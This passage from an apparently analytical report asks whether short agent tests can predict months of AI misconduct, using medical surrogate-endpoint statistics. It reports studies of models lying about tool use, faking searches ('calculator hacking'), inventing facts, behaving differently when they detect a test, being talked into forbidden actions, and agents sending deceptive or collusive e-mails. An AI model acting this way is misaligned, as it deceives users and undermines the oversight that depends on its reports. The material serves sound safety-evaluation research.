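Fluoride would have passed the SABRE thresholds. It raised bone density by 10 to 12 percent at two places in the hip over four years. Even half of that gain after two years would have been well above the 3.07 percent needed to predict fewer hip fractures. Researchers calculated the thresholds from drugs that left the relation between bone density and strength intact, so the thresholds don't protect against a drug that changes it.

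IFP regards fluoride as an exception because it altered the bone mineral directly, and considers its failure largely irrelevant to most osteoporosis drugs. The argument is convincing for drugs known to work through bone cells. It is less helpful for a drug with a new mechanism, because researchers worked out why fluoride was different only after the trial had shown that it caused fractures. Researchers likewise explained flecainide's harm only after CAST had shown it.

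Researchers can test the link between density and strength before a drug reaches patients by giving it to animals and measuring how much force it takes to break their bones. IFP reports that the FDA now expects evidence of this kind before human trials, and that fluoride would not have passed. This test is more useful than a list of known exceptions because nobody has to guess the mechanism in advance. However, it only detects weaknesses in the bone. If a drug made patients dizzy, they might fall and break more bones even though their bones were stronger.

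The density measurements also contained two possible warnings. First, fluoride's effect on the spine was extraordinarily large, and a line fitted to small effects is unreliable far outside their range. But romosozumab also had an unusually large effect, and it prevented fractures, so a large effect is a reason for further checks, not rejection. Second, density fell in the forearm while it rose in the spine and hip. A researcher who measured several bones would have seen that fluoride did not add bone everywhere, but could not have predicted from this that fractures would triple.

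A trial that counted fractures settled the question. It needed only 202 women because the harm was large, and detecting a smaller harm would have taken a much larger trial.

The FDA's announcement specifies the patients, the measurement and the time, but it does not restrict the type of drug. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, argues that a drug with a new mechanism may need more evidence. Kawaguchi also stresses that the qualification concerns average differences between treatment groups. It does not show that a woman whose own bone density rises will avoid a fracture.

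Statisticians have tried to build such differences into the analysis. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) lets the relation between surrogate and outcome vary between classes of treatment, so that analysts don't have to choose between pooling all the drugs and studying each class separately. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) builds on the 2025 method of simulating shifts in this relation, but estimates the size of the shifts from several completed trials instead of having analysts choose it. The estimate depends on which treatments those trials tested. For example, nobody could have used trials of drugs that act on bone cells to estimate how far fluoride would depart from the pattern.

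## What would these criteria require of short agentic tasks?

The FDA accepted hip bone density in place of fractures after researchers gathered dozens of trials that measured both. A developer who wants to judge safeguards by short tests would need similar evidence that a safeguard's effect on misconduct in one-hour tasks predicts its effect over three months of operation.

### Someone has to observe the true outcome

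Every criterion compares the surrogate with the true outcome, so someone has to run agents for three months, some with the intervention and some without, and count the instances of misconduct.

"Three months of operation" can mean different things. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, treats the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether the system remembers anything between sessions as separate properties. If an agent starts each day with an empty memory, three months amount to ninety one-day tests, and a good sample of single days would be enough to estimate the total. But an agent that keeps notes and resumes unfinished work can drift over weeks. The definition should therefore specify what the agent retains, which tools it has, and what software stores its memory and carries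 out its actions.

A study of long-run behaviour should also specify what it means by an hour, and record both the time that passes and the number of actions the agent takes. The time horizon, a common measure of AI progress, is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. An agent may finish a "one-hour task" in a few minutes.

A developer may not be able to avoid the long observation by making the short tasks more realistic, because a much more realistic test can still miss half of the problem. Raman and colleagues tried to work out how much realism would help for the medical language models whose accuracy was 95 percent on written cases and 34 percent with real users. Accuracy fell to 83 percent when patients instead of doctors wrote the questions, and to 64 percent when the questions also came in a conversation. A better test could include both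 changes, which account for 31 of the 61 points lost. The other 30 points were lost only in a trial with real users, who made the final decisions themselves. This is a single case, and Raman and colleagues warn that the figures may not carry over to others.

Observers also have to notice the misconduct. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, readers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If reviewers catch half of the misconduct in each group of agents, the treatment effect will look half as large as it is.

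Kaur recommends checking a test on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. In a three-month study, the laboratory could plant agents it had trained to start misbehaving after several weeks, and count how many the reviewers found.

### How many agent-months does a rare event take?

Suppose an agent has a probability p of serious misconduct in any month, and the months are independent. The chance of seeing no misconduct in n agent-months is (1 − p)ⁿ. It falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n, so after n agent-months without an event, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three.

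To rule out a rate of one serious incident per 10,000 agent-months, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 agent-months without an incident. Kaur gives the exact number as 29,956 independent trials. Ten thousand agents would have to run for three months, and a single serious incident would mean the test could not rule out that rate.

One-hour tasks are much cheaper, but 30,000 of them without misconduct only rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour. At that rate, an agent that runs continuously for a month (720 hours) would have a 7 percent chance of misconduct. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 per month, the developer would need about 21.6 million one-hour tasks without misconduct. Even then, the developer would have to assume that an agent is no more likely to misbehave in its five-hundredth hour than in its first, which is what the exercise is supposed to test.

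Months from the same agent are not fully independent either. With three months per agent and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the correction for clustered observations raises the requirement from 30,000 to 36,000 agent-months. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule of three to conversations with agents, adds that the count must restart when the mix of tasks changes. It must also restart if the developer replaces the model halfway through.

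All this would only put an upper limit on the rate for one version of the agent. Validation requires measuring treatment effects, which is harder. Kaur calculates that if the original rate of harm is 1 in 100, an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving takes 3,679 trials in each group. The number of trials grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. Testing a safeguard that reduces misconduct from 1 in 10,000 agent-months to 1 in 20,000 would therefore take about 370,000 agent-months with the safeguard and as many without it.

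*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to estimate, with less testing, how often a model makes a rare error. The method partly or wholly reverses what the model learned in its latest round of training, and pushes further in that direction until errors are common enough to count. It then extends the trend, which is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, back to the model of interest. Before applying this to misconduct over months, a developer would have to show that the line stays straight for that kind of behaviour. That requires some direct counts of the rare event, so any validation study will probably have to start with more common misconduct.

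### Models with equal scores

For agents, the Prentice criterion means that if two models score the same on the short tasks, knowing which safety training each received should not improve predictions of their long-run behaviour.

A laboratory could test this by training many copies of a model, each randomly assigned to training A or training B. Their scores would differ because training involves chance and because the laboratory could vary the length of training and the data used. The laboratory would then run every copy for three months and compare copies with equal scores. The table shows an invented result, with misconduct per 1,000 tasks in the first column and per 1,000 agent-days in the others.

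| Short tasks | Three months, training A | Three months, training B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 |

With either training, models that do better on the short tasks also do better over three months. But models with training B commit three more acts of misconduct per 1,000 agent-days than models with training A that have the same score. This would happen if training B used exercises that resemble the test. If a developer replaced a model from training A that scored 8 with one from training B that scored 4, misconduct on the test would fall by half, but misconduct in operation would rise from 4 to 5 acts per 1,000 agent-days.

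Random assignment doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, for the same reason as in the fever example. If the laboratory starts from several base models, some will be more prone to misconduct than others. A base model that is more prone to it may score 4 only with the better training, while one that is less prone scores 4 with either. Models with equal scores then differ in more than their training, so the laboratory should compare copies of the same base model.

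As in medicine, finding no difference between the columns would be only weak evidence that the criterion holds. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, shows this with data from a marketing experiment on 64,000 customers, in which early signals such as website visits stood in for purchases. The estimates based on these signals were off by 25 percent, and their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the correct effect only 7 percent of the time. A statistical check meant to reveal such problems detected one in only 11 percent of the analyses. In another experiment, with 14 million users, the check did detect the problem. A laboratory that compares a few dozen trained models has far less data than either experiment, so it could easily miss a violation that ruins its forecasts.

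### Effects across many interventions

Schultzberg treats each change to an AI product like a clinical trial and proves that a test can satisfy the Prentice criterion while completely failing trial-level association, or the reverse. The proof gives an example of each. In the first, shown below, every change affects users only through the quality that the test measures, so the Prentice criterion holds within each change. Trial-level association fails because a one-point gain on the test corresponds to a different effect on users for each change.

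| Change | Effect on the test | Value of one point | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Whether a change gains one point or two on the test, it is as likely to harm users as to help them, so the effect on the test doesn't help predict even the direction of the effect on users.

In the opposite example, each change raises the test score and the outcome by the same amount, but both also vary between users for unrelated reasons. Across changes, the effect on the test score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. The Prentice criterion still fails, because a user's score only roughly reflects what the change did, so knowing whether the user received the change still helps predict their outcome.

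A developer deciding about the next safeguard needs the trial-level association, which is estimated from a collection of past interventions with known effects on both short-task scores and long-run behaviour. Comparing models with equal short-task scores cannot replace that collection, but it is still useful because a difference in their long-run behaviour is a sign of misconduct that the short tasks miss.

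Measurement error makes such a collection harder to interpret. In Schultzberg's main example, an agent answers support requests, and the true R² between effects on the test and effects on users is 0.6. Real differences between changes account for 80 percent of the variation in measured effects on the test and 50 percent of the variation in measured effects on users, and the rest is noise. An analyst who doesn't correct for the noise will find an R² of about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and may discard a useful test.

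Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known error variances, as in some medical meta-analyses. The correction is accurate on average but needs a lot of data. In simulations with 200 changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation in each measure, the corrected estimate was typically off by 0.17.

Even with an R² of 0.6, most changes would still need a live experiment. In the same example, Schultzberg calculates when a company could skip the experiment and keep the risk of a wrong decision at 10 percent or less. It could release a change if the test score rose by at least 2.94 points and reject it if the score fell by at least 3.02 points. Only 20 percent of the changes would meet one of these thresholds.

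The number of interventions matters as much as the precision of each measurement. If ten independent interventions gave an R² of 0.65, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.91, even with perfect measurements. With thirty, it would run from 0.39 to 0.82.

A laboratory that reaches thirty by counting every version of its own model does not have thirty independent cases, because the versions are related. Linguists have the same problem. Spanish and Italian share many features because both descend from Latin, so treating them as two separate examples of a pattern counts some of the evidence twice. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes how linguists and biologists have dealt with this, by sampling unrelated cases or by including the family tree in the analysis.

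Successive versions of an AI model often share training data, code and graders. Comparing each version with and without a safeguard removes differences in their usual behaviour, but related versions may still respond to the safeguard in similar ways. Suppose thirty interventions come from three model lineages, ten from each, and effects within a lineage have a correlation of 0.5. After correcting for clustering, the thirty are equivalent to only five or six independent interventions. This is acceptable if a developer only wants to judge the next change to the same lineage, but the validation then applies only to that lineage.

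A laboratory can also overestimate the association if it uses the first hour of each three-month run as the short task, because the two measurements would then share some of their errors. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.86. The laboratory should therefore use separate runs for the short tasks.

Screening is a more serious problem, because developers release mainly the models that did well on their tests, and so have long-run data on few others. If the analyst also subtracts the measurement error, so little variation may remain that the corrected figure is meaningless. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated R² was 1 when the true value was 0.6, although one might expect such a narrow selection to make the association look weaker.

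Grader errors do not lower R² if the error rates are the same for every version. With equal error rates, the grader in the example at the start would shrink every effect by 15 percent. But it was 3 percentage points worse at recognising good outputs from the changed system. Because 65 percent of that system's outputs were good, a true gain of 2 points was measured as 0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 points.

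If the developer knows only that the grader's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, a result of −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2. The remedy is to have people grade a sample of outputs from both versions.

In Schultzberg's test on 183 headline experiments, R² was only 0.023 even after correction for noise. Noise would have reduced the true R² by only about a third, so it was not the main problem. To skip the live experiment, a new headline would have had to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible. The method can evidently reject a poor surrogate, but Schultzberg applies it only to product metrics, not to misconduct over months.

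### Which interventions, tools and durations?

A developer would have to define the context of use at least as narrowly as the FDA did for bone density. An example would be "changes to the safety training of coding agents with internet access, over periods of up to three months, for models no more capable than those in the study".

Pooling different types of intervention can create an association that is absent within each type. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change, each with an R² of exactly zero between effects on the test score and effects on the outcome. On average, changes in one class lower both by 3 points, and changes in the other raise both by 3 points. An analyst who pools the classes finds an R² of 0.81. The test score would then help the analyst tell the classes apart, but not tell a good change from a bad one within either class. The same could happen if a laboratory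 pooled small adjustments to its instructions with entirely new models, because new models may do better on both the test and the outcome.

A few unusual interventions can make the rule unreliable even when the analyst estimates R² correctly. In another simulation, one change in five came from a group in which the test was a poor guide to the outcome. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33. Yet 26 percent of the changes released under the rule were useless or harmful, when the maximum was supposed to be 10 percent. Fluoride was a similar exception among osteoporosis drugs.

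Tools belong in the description because they determine what an agent can do. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, an agent differs from the same model without tools in the information it receives, the actions open to it, its interaction with its surroundings, and its internal processing. A validation for agents that can only edit files would not cover agents that can send e-mail. Standing instructions also matter, since *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that small changes to them consistently altered agents' behaviour.

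The count of misconduct in one hour is a short-run version of the long-run count, much as early employment was in the Californian job-training study. Technology firms use such measures widely. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects the firms' experience, reports that these measures often work well but may fail when the outcome is a rare, one-time event, or when the product is new or has changed radically. Both exceptions probably apply here, because serious misconduct is rare and a new model can be a radical change.

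The reliability of a short test may also depend on the model's capability. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) found that some agents refused a harmful request at first but carried it out later. This was uncommon among the strongest models and much more common among weaker ones, so the first response was a better guide to later conduct for some models than for others. A short test validated on today's models may not be valid for more capable ones, and this result doesn't show whether it would become more or less reliable.

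### From an hour to a month in three steps

Three months of continuous operation is more than 2,000 times as long as an hour. When technology firms use short experiments to predict later effects, the gap is usually much smaller. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data from experiments at Netflix to predict effects after 63 days, four and a half times as long.

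A laboratory could work in steps, checking whether effects over an hour predict effects over a day, whether effects over a day predict effects over a week, and whether effects over a week predict effects over a month. The early steps need fewer resources, so the laboratory could test many interventions in them and only a few in month-long runs.

Suppose each of the three steps has an R² of 0.8. If each effect depends only on the one before it, the figures multiply:

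R² from hour to month = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

Three good steps therefore produce a mediocre prediction, since an R² of 0.51 reduces the margin of error by only 30 percent compared with having no surrogate. Each step would need an R² of about 0.93 for the overall R² to reach 0.8. Adding a fourth step, from one month to three, also with an R² of 0.8, would lower the overall R² to 0.41.

Multiplying the steps assumes that each effect depends only on the previous one. Without that assumption, three steps of 0.8 are compatible with any overall R² from 0.03 to 1. If a lasting trait of the model shapes its conduct over every period, the one-hour test can predict the month better than 0.51 suggests. It can also predict the month worse, for example if the hour mainly predicts careless mistakes on the first day, while the week depends mainly on whether the agent pursues its own goals. Because of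 this uncertainty, the laboratory should measure at least some interventions over both an hour and a month.

Similar methods exist for long-running treatments. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) links shorter periods together by assuming that earlier and later measures are related in the same way in every period. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes a method that extrapolates over time by assuming that the future depends only on the present state, and always in the same way.

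The assumption of a constant relation is doubtful for agents, because their memory accumulates and their work changes. A laboratory that has observed agents for three months can check the assumption within those three months. To make any claim about the sixth month or the second year, it has to assume that the pattern continues.

### A validation study

Suppose a laboratory takes ten base models from different lineages, including openly available models from other developers. It makes four copies of each model and gives each copy a different safety training, which makes 40 interventions. It then runs 400 agents for three months on each of the 50 versions, including the untreated base models, for a total of 20,000 agents. Each version also completes 5,000 one-hour tasks in separate runs. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) used a much smaller paired design, running the same 180 scenarios with a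 limit of 4 exchanges and again with a limit of 10, but it compared levels of unsafe behaviour rather than the effects of safeguards.

The trainings should differ widely in quality, because interventions with similar effects reveal little about the association. Some should closely resemble the short tasks, since practising similar exercises is the most obvious way to improve the score without improving conduct. The laboratory must not drop a training because the agents that received it did badly on the short tasks. Some of the agents will probably behave badly, so all of them should work in a closed copy of a real workplace. The study can then validate the short tasks only against long-run behaviour in that copy, and the laboratory would have to check separately whether agents behave the same way outside it.

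Choosing what to count involves a difficult compromise. Suppose agents commit serious misconduct on 4 of every 1,000 agent-days, misconduct on different days of the same run has a correlation of 0.1, and the effects of the trainings have a standard deviation of 1.4 per 1,000 agent-days. With 400 agents per version, about half of the variation in the measured long-run effects would be noise. If the laboratory also counted minor violations, and this made both the rate and the effects ten times as large, only about 9 percent of the variation would be noise. The estimate of R² would be much better but would mostly concern minor violations. Bone density researchers had a similar problem with hip fractures, which were too rare to give a precise result.

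Even with the broader count, 40 interventions would leave a margin of error of roughly 0.25 on either side of an R² of 0.6, and a wider one if trainings of the same base model had similar effects. The laboratory could improve the prediction by combining several short measures, such as broken rules, false reports and attempts to gain access. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) shows how to evaluate such a combination across trials as a single surrogate.

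Before the study begins, the laboratory should publish its definitions, its analysis and the results that would count against the short tasks. It could set aside one randomly chosen training intervention from each of the ten base models and use the other 30 to predict the long-run effects of these ten. If the 95 percent prediction intervals are correct and the errors are independent, three or more of the ten results would fall outside them only about 1 percent of the time. Three or more misses would therefore be strong evidence that the short tasks are less reliable than the analysis implies.

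The intervals can be correct but too wide for the test to be useful, so the laboratory should also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest improvement in the short-task score that would predict an improvement in the long runs. If none of the 40 trainings improves the score by that much, the short tasks cannot replace the long runs, whatever the R².

The laboratory should also count how many of the harmful trainings the short tasks identify, because overall agreement can be high simply because most interventions have little effect. At Netflix, conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results about 95 percent of the time but identified only 65 to 79 percent of the changes that were worth launching. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also found that some models that forecast whether an agent's actions will lead to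 harm were accurate overall but missed many of the dangerous cases.

A single clear reversal would be more worrying than a modest R². Suppose one intervention reduces misconduct on the short tasks but increases it over three months, and both effects are too large to be due to chance, even with 40 interventions tested. The laboratory could then keep using the short tasks only for interventions that it can distinguish from this one in advance, and it would have to check that the distinction holds for new interventions.

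## How well have short AI tests predicted later behaviour?

Researchers have tested parts of the link between short tests and long-run behaviour, but none of the studies below measured how several interventions affected both short tasks and months of operation. There is also little research. In a first search for papers on long agent tasks, Chen and colleagues kept 1,419 and classed only 10 as work on the theory, limits or oversight of long-running agents. Their search terms partly explain the low count, since a later targeted search added 128 papers, mostly on those subjects.

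### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI has run the largest comparison of forecasts with later behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the reply for a particular kind of misbehaviour. After the release, they apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

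The surrogate is the rate of misbehaviour in replayed conversations, and the later outcome is the rate in real use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts. The study has three interventions, each a change from one model to the next.

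For nine of the content categories, the researchers could compare the replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, this gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

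Part of this gap comes from one category. The hard prompts on extremism produced no unsafe replies from any model, and the researchers counted these three ties as misses. In the other ten cases, the replay was right in nine and the hard prompts in seven. When the real change was smaller than 1.5-fold, the replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9. Small changes matter less and are partly noise, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be small.

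The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were often fairly close, with a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with this error would be about 7 or 15.

A simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, it was closer in 8.

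The average score depends heavily on a few common kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the rates of the three that affect it most, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that the model would invent facts half as often, but the model invented them more often. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay predicted that this would become less common, but it became more common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

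To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The replayed and real rates should have matched, because the model and the conversations were the same. They differed for the categories with the largest errors, so the main fault was in the replay software and its imitation of the tools. Without that fault, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers have since corrected what they believe was the main cause, and forecasts for later models can show whether the correction works.

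The forecasts were blind, but the researchers did not finish them before GPT-5.4 came out. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the method after the release, and registered a second set on 20 April, one day before they looked at the results. They later corrected two errors in their comparison, both of which had favoured the replay. This makes it more credible that the replay did not beat the assumption of no change.

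The replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for, though the evidence is a single case involving a fairly common behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit found it in the replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have discovered it before the release.

### What the correlation of 0.91 measures

Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates (20 categories in each of three releases), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, which gives an R² of 0.83. An R² this high would be excellent for a surrogate in medicine, but the comparison is limited because each point in a medical analysis is a trial, while most of the variation here comes from differences between kinds of misbehaviour.

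Some kinds of unwanted behaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, invented facts 70 times as often as it produced extremist content. Anyone who knows roughly how common each kind is can make forecasts that correlate highly with the real rates, without any information about the new model. Similarly, a doctor can predict that heart disease will kill more people next year than appendicitis, whatever new drugs arrive. Across the 20 categories, the correlation with the published GPT-5.4 rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

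Trial-level association compares changes in the surrogate with changes in the outcome. For the 27 cases with published figures, the correlation between the change in the replay and the change in real use is about 0.60 on a logarithmic scale (an R² of 0.36). This is not a proper trial-level estimate, because all 27 cases come from the same three releases. A proper estimate would follow one kind of misbehaviour across many releases. The next table does this for two kinds, again in cases per 100,000 replies.

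| Step | Hate, replay | Hate, real use | Sexual content, replay | Sexual content, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 12 → 20 | 11 → 38 | 58 → 65 | 69 → 53 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38 → 28 | 38 → 18 | 56 → 38 | 53 → 89 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 14 → 25 | 18 → 39 | 100 → 92 | 89 → 110 |

The replay got the direction of change right in all three steps for four of the nine categories, including hate, though it understated the change for hate. Sexual content was the only category it got wrong in all three. Coin tosses would, on average, get about one category right in all three steps and about one wrong in all three, so the replay probably carries some information about changes. Three steps are far too few to tell how much, or whether sexual content is a real exception.

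In a companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with five OpenAI models. To remove the differences between categories, they ranked the models within each category, first by their rate in the replay and then by their rate in real use. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 over 18 categories.

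Of these results, this one comes closest to an association across interventions, because each model differs from the last in its training. But it compares how often models misbehave, not how much a particular training method changes their behaviour. The five models also come from one company, so they are probably as closely related as successive versions of a single model.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a grader found any fault in their replies. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with results from Petri, a tool that runs automated safety audits. The two agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. They evidently measure something in common, which the researchers suggest may be a model's general quality. But both are short tests, so their agreement can't show that either predicts later behaviour.

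### From single replies to agents with tools

OpenAI measured the outcome for GPT-5.4 in the second and third weeks after its release. The data cover many separate replies from that period, but no agent that worked for the whole two weeks. Because the surrogate and the outcome both concern one reply at a time, the study tests whether behaviour in a replay carries over to real use, not whether behaviour over a short period predicts behaviour over a long one.

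This difference matters for agents because their earlier actions shape their later ones. In a replay, an earlier model has usually written every reply but the last, so the new model never has to continue a plan it started badly or explain a false statement it made the day before. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found that this did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. Their result is good evidence for leaving further turns out of a chat forecast, but weak evidence about agents that keep notes for weeks.

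Rates in real use also changed while the model stayed the same. In a typical category, they varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. Changes to the standing instructions explain some of this, and changes in what users ask may also contribute. A forecast that is correct for two weeks could therefore be wrong two months later.

Serious misconduct may also be too rare for the method to measure. OpenAI does not expect it to work for behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends targeted tests instead.

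The researchers also extended the method to coding agents, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. A session can involve hundreds of actions, such as running commands or editing files. An unreleased model could do damage if it repeated these actions on live systems, so another model simulated the results. To keep the results realistic, this simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results, and read-only versions of network services.

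A third model then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them. Random guessing would give 50 percent. A better judge might still find differences, although the researchers strengthened the judge along with the simulator.

When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. This shows that the simulation is realistic, but the comparison involves no intervention, because the same model acted in both sets of sessions. The forecast was that the next model, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories. Comparing that forecast with GPT-5.5's behaviour in real sessions would test the method on a change of model.

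Ordinary chats are much less useful for predicting how agents will behave. Sheahan and Carroll tracked six categories closely tied to agentic work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Their forecasts from public chats had errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories they tracked.

Models seldom identify replayed conversations as tests. This is a clear advantage over most tests, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of the replayed ones and 99 to 100 percent of those from conventional tests. Conventional tests were often recognisable from their format, for example when a prompt read like an exam question.

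GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed a similar pattern. The model reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 27 percent of cases in tests designed to reveal scheming, compared with 0.018 percent in real use and 0.007 percent in the replay. The low rate in the replay removes one reason a test might mislead, but only for the chat replies in which the researchers measured it.

### The same models in shorter and longer conversations

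A few studies vary the length of the test. In *BLINDSPOT*, a simulated user tries to talk an agent into an action that its rules forbid, and changes tactics according to the agent's answers. The researchers ended the conversation after one, four or eight turns, or let it finish, which took about 15 turns on average. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agent did something forbidden, for eight of the 13 models.

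| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

The one-turn test greatly understates the final rate, but it ranks all 13 models in the same order as the full test, apart from ties.

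But the models, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6, differ so much that they were easy to rank. Among the five safest models, the final rates range from 2 to 8 percent, while the one-turn test gives only 0 or 1 percent. A developer choosing between two good versions of a model would learn almost nothing from it. The two measures also overlap, because a full conversation includes a first turn in which the agent can fail.

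The rise with length is partly due to the user's persistence. When the simulated user could not see the agent's answers and adapt to them, GPT-4o's full-length rate fell from 22 to 11 percent. An agent that works alone for a month may face no such opponent, and its difficulties may come from its own mistakes.

The study is not entirely consistent about when failures happen. None of the 16 unsafe conversations it traces turn by turn went wrong in the first four turns. In the table, however, GPT-4o has already reached half its final failure rate after four turns. The table is the better guide, because 16 conversations are too few to represent more than 2,500.

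The paired runs in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* had a similar result. The rate of unsafe behaviour in the category "long-horizon instability" rose from 62.9 to 80.0 percent when the limit was ten exchanges instead of four. Neither study compared safeguards, so neither provides evidence about trial-level association, and both lengthened the test by only a few turns.

### Misconduct that became rarer over a simulated year

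In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents over a much longer simulated period, 365 days, using Vending-Bench Arena. In this business simulation, typically four agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Each agent starts with 500 dollars, orders stock, sets prices, and tries to earn as much as it can. The agents can email each other, and their instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception.

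The study covers 20 simulated years, 13 models and 2,583 e-mails between agents. A classifier counted an e-mail as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or a proposal to coordinate prices or divide the market. It classified 12.6 percent of the e-mails as misaligned, and 59 of the 79 agents sent at least one of these.

The odds that an e-mail was misaligned fell by about 10 percent every 30 days during the year (odds ratio 0.895, 95 percent confidence interval 0.836 to 0.959). If this trend was constant, the odds at the end of the year were about a quarter of those at the start, with a confidence interval from a ninth to three fifths. The researchers had expected misconduct to increase, because agents tend to lose track of their work over long periods and people in repeated games often stop cooperating as the end approaches.

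For example, if 20 percent of e-mails were misaligned at first (an invented figure), about 6 percent would be misaligned at the end of the year, and the average over the year would be about 12 percent. A developer who tested only the first few days would overestimate the year's rate by two thirds. In *BLINDSPOT*, the shorter test underestimated the final rate. A short test can therefore err in either direction, so developers can't correct its results with a standard factor.

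Li and colleagues offer three explanations for the decline. Agents may test their competitors early and then settle into a routine, they may make less effort to influence competitors as the end approaches, or the worst offenders may go bankrupt and drop out. Bankruptcies can't explain the whole decline, because the odds also fell within individual agents, by about 11 percent every 30 days.

The decline may also have more to do with mistakes than with dishonesty. False factual claims accounted for about 65 percent of the misaligned e-mails, and the agent showed no clear intent to deceive in any of the 131 such cases with available reasoning. The researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some intent. In a check of 50 e-mails, the classifier's first stage also missed 43 percent of those that a person had labelled as misaligned.

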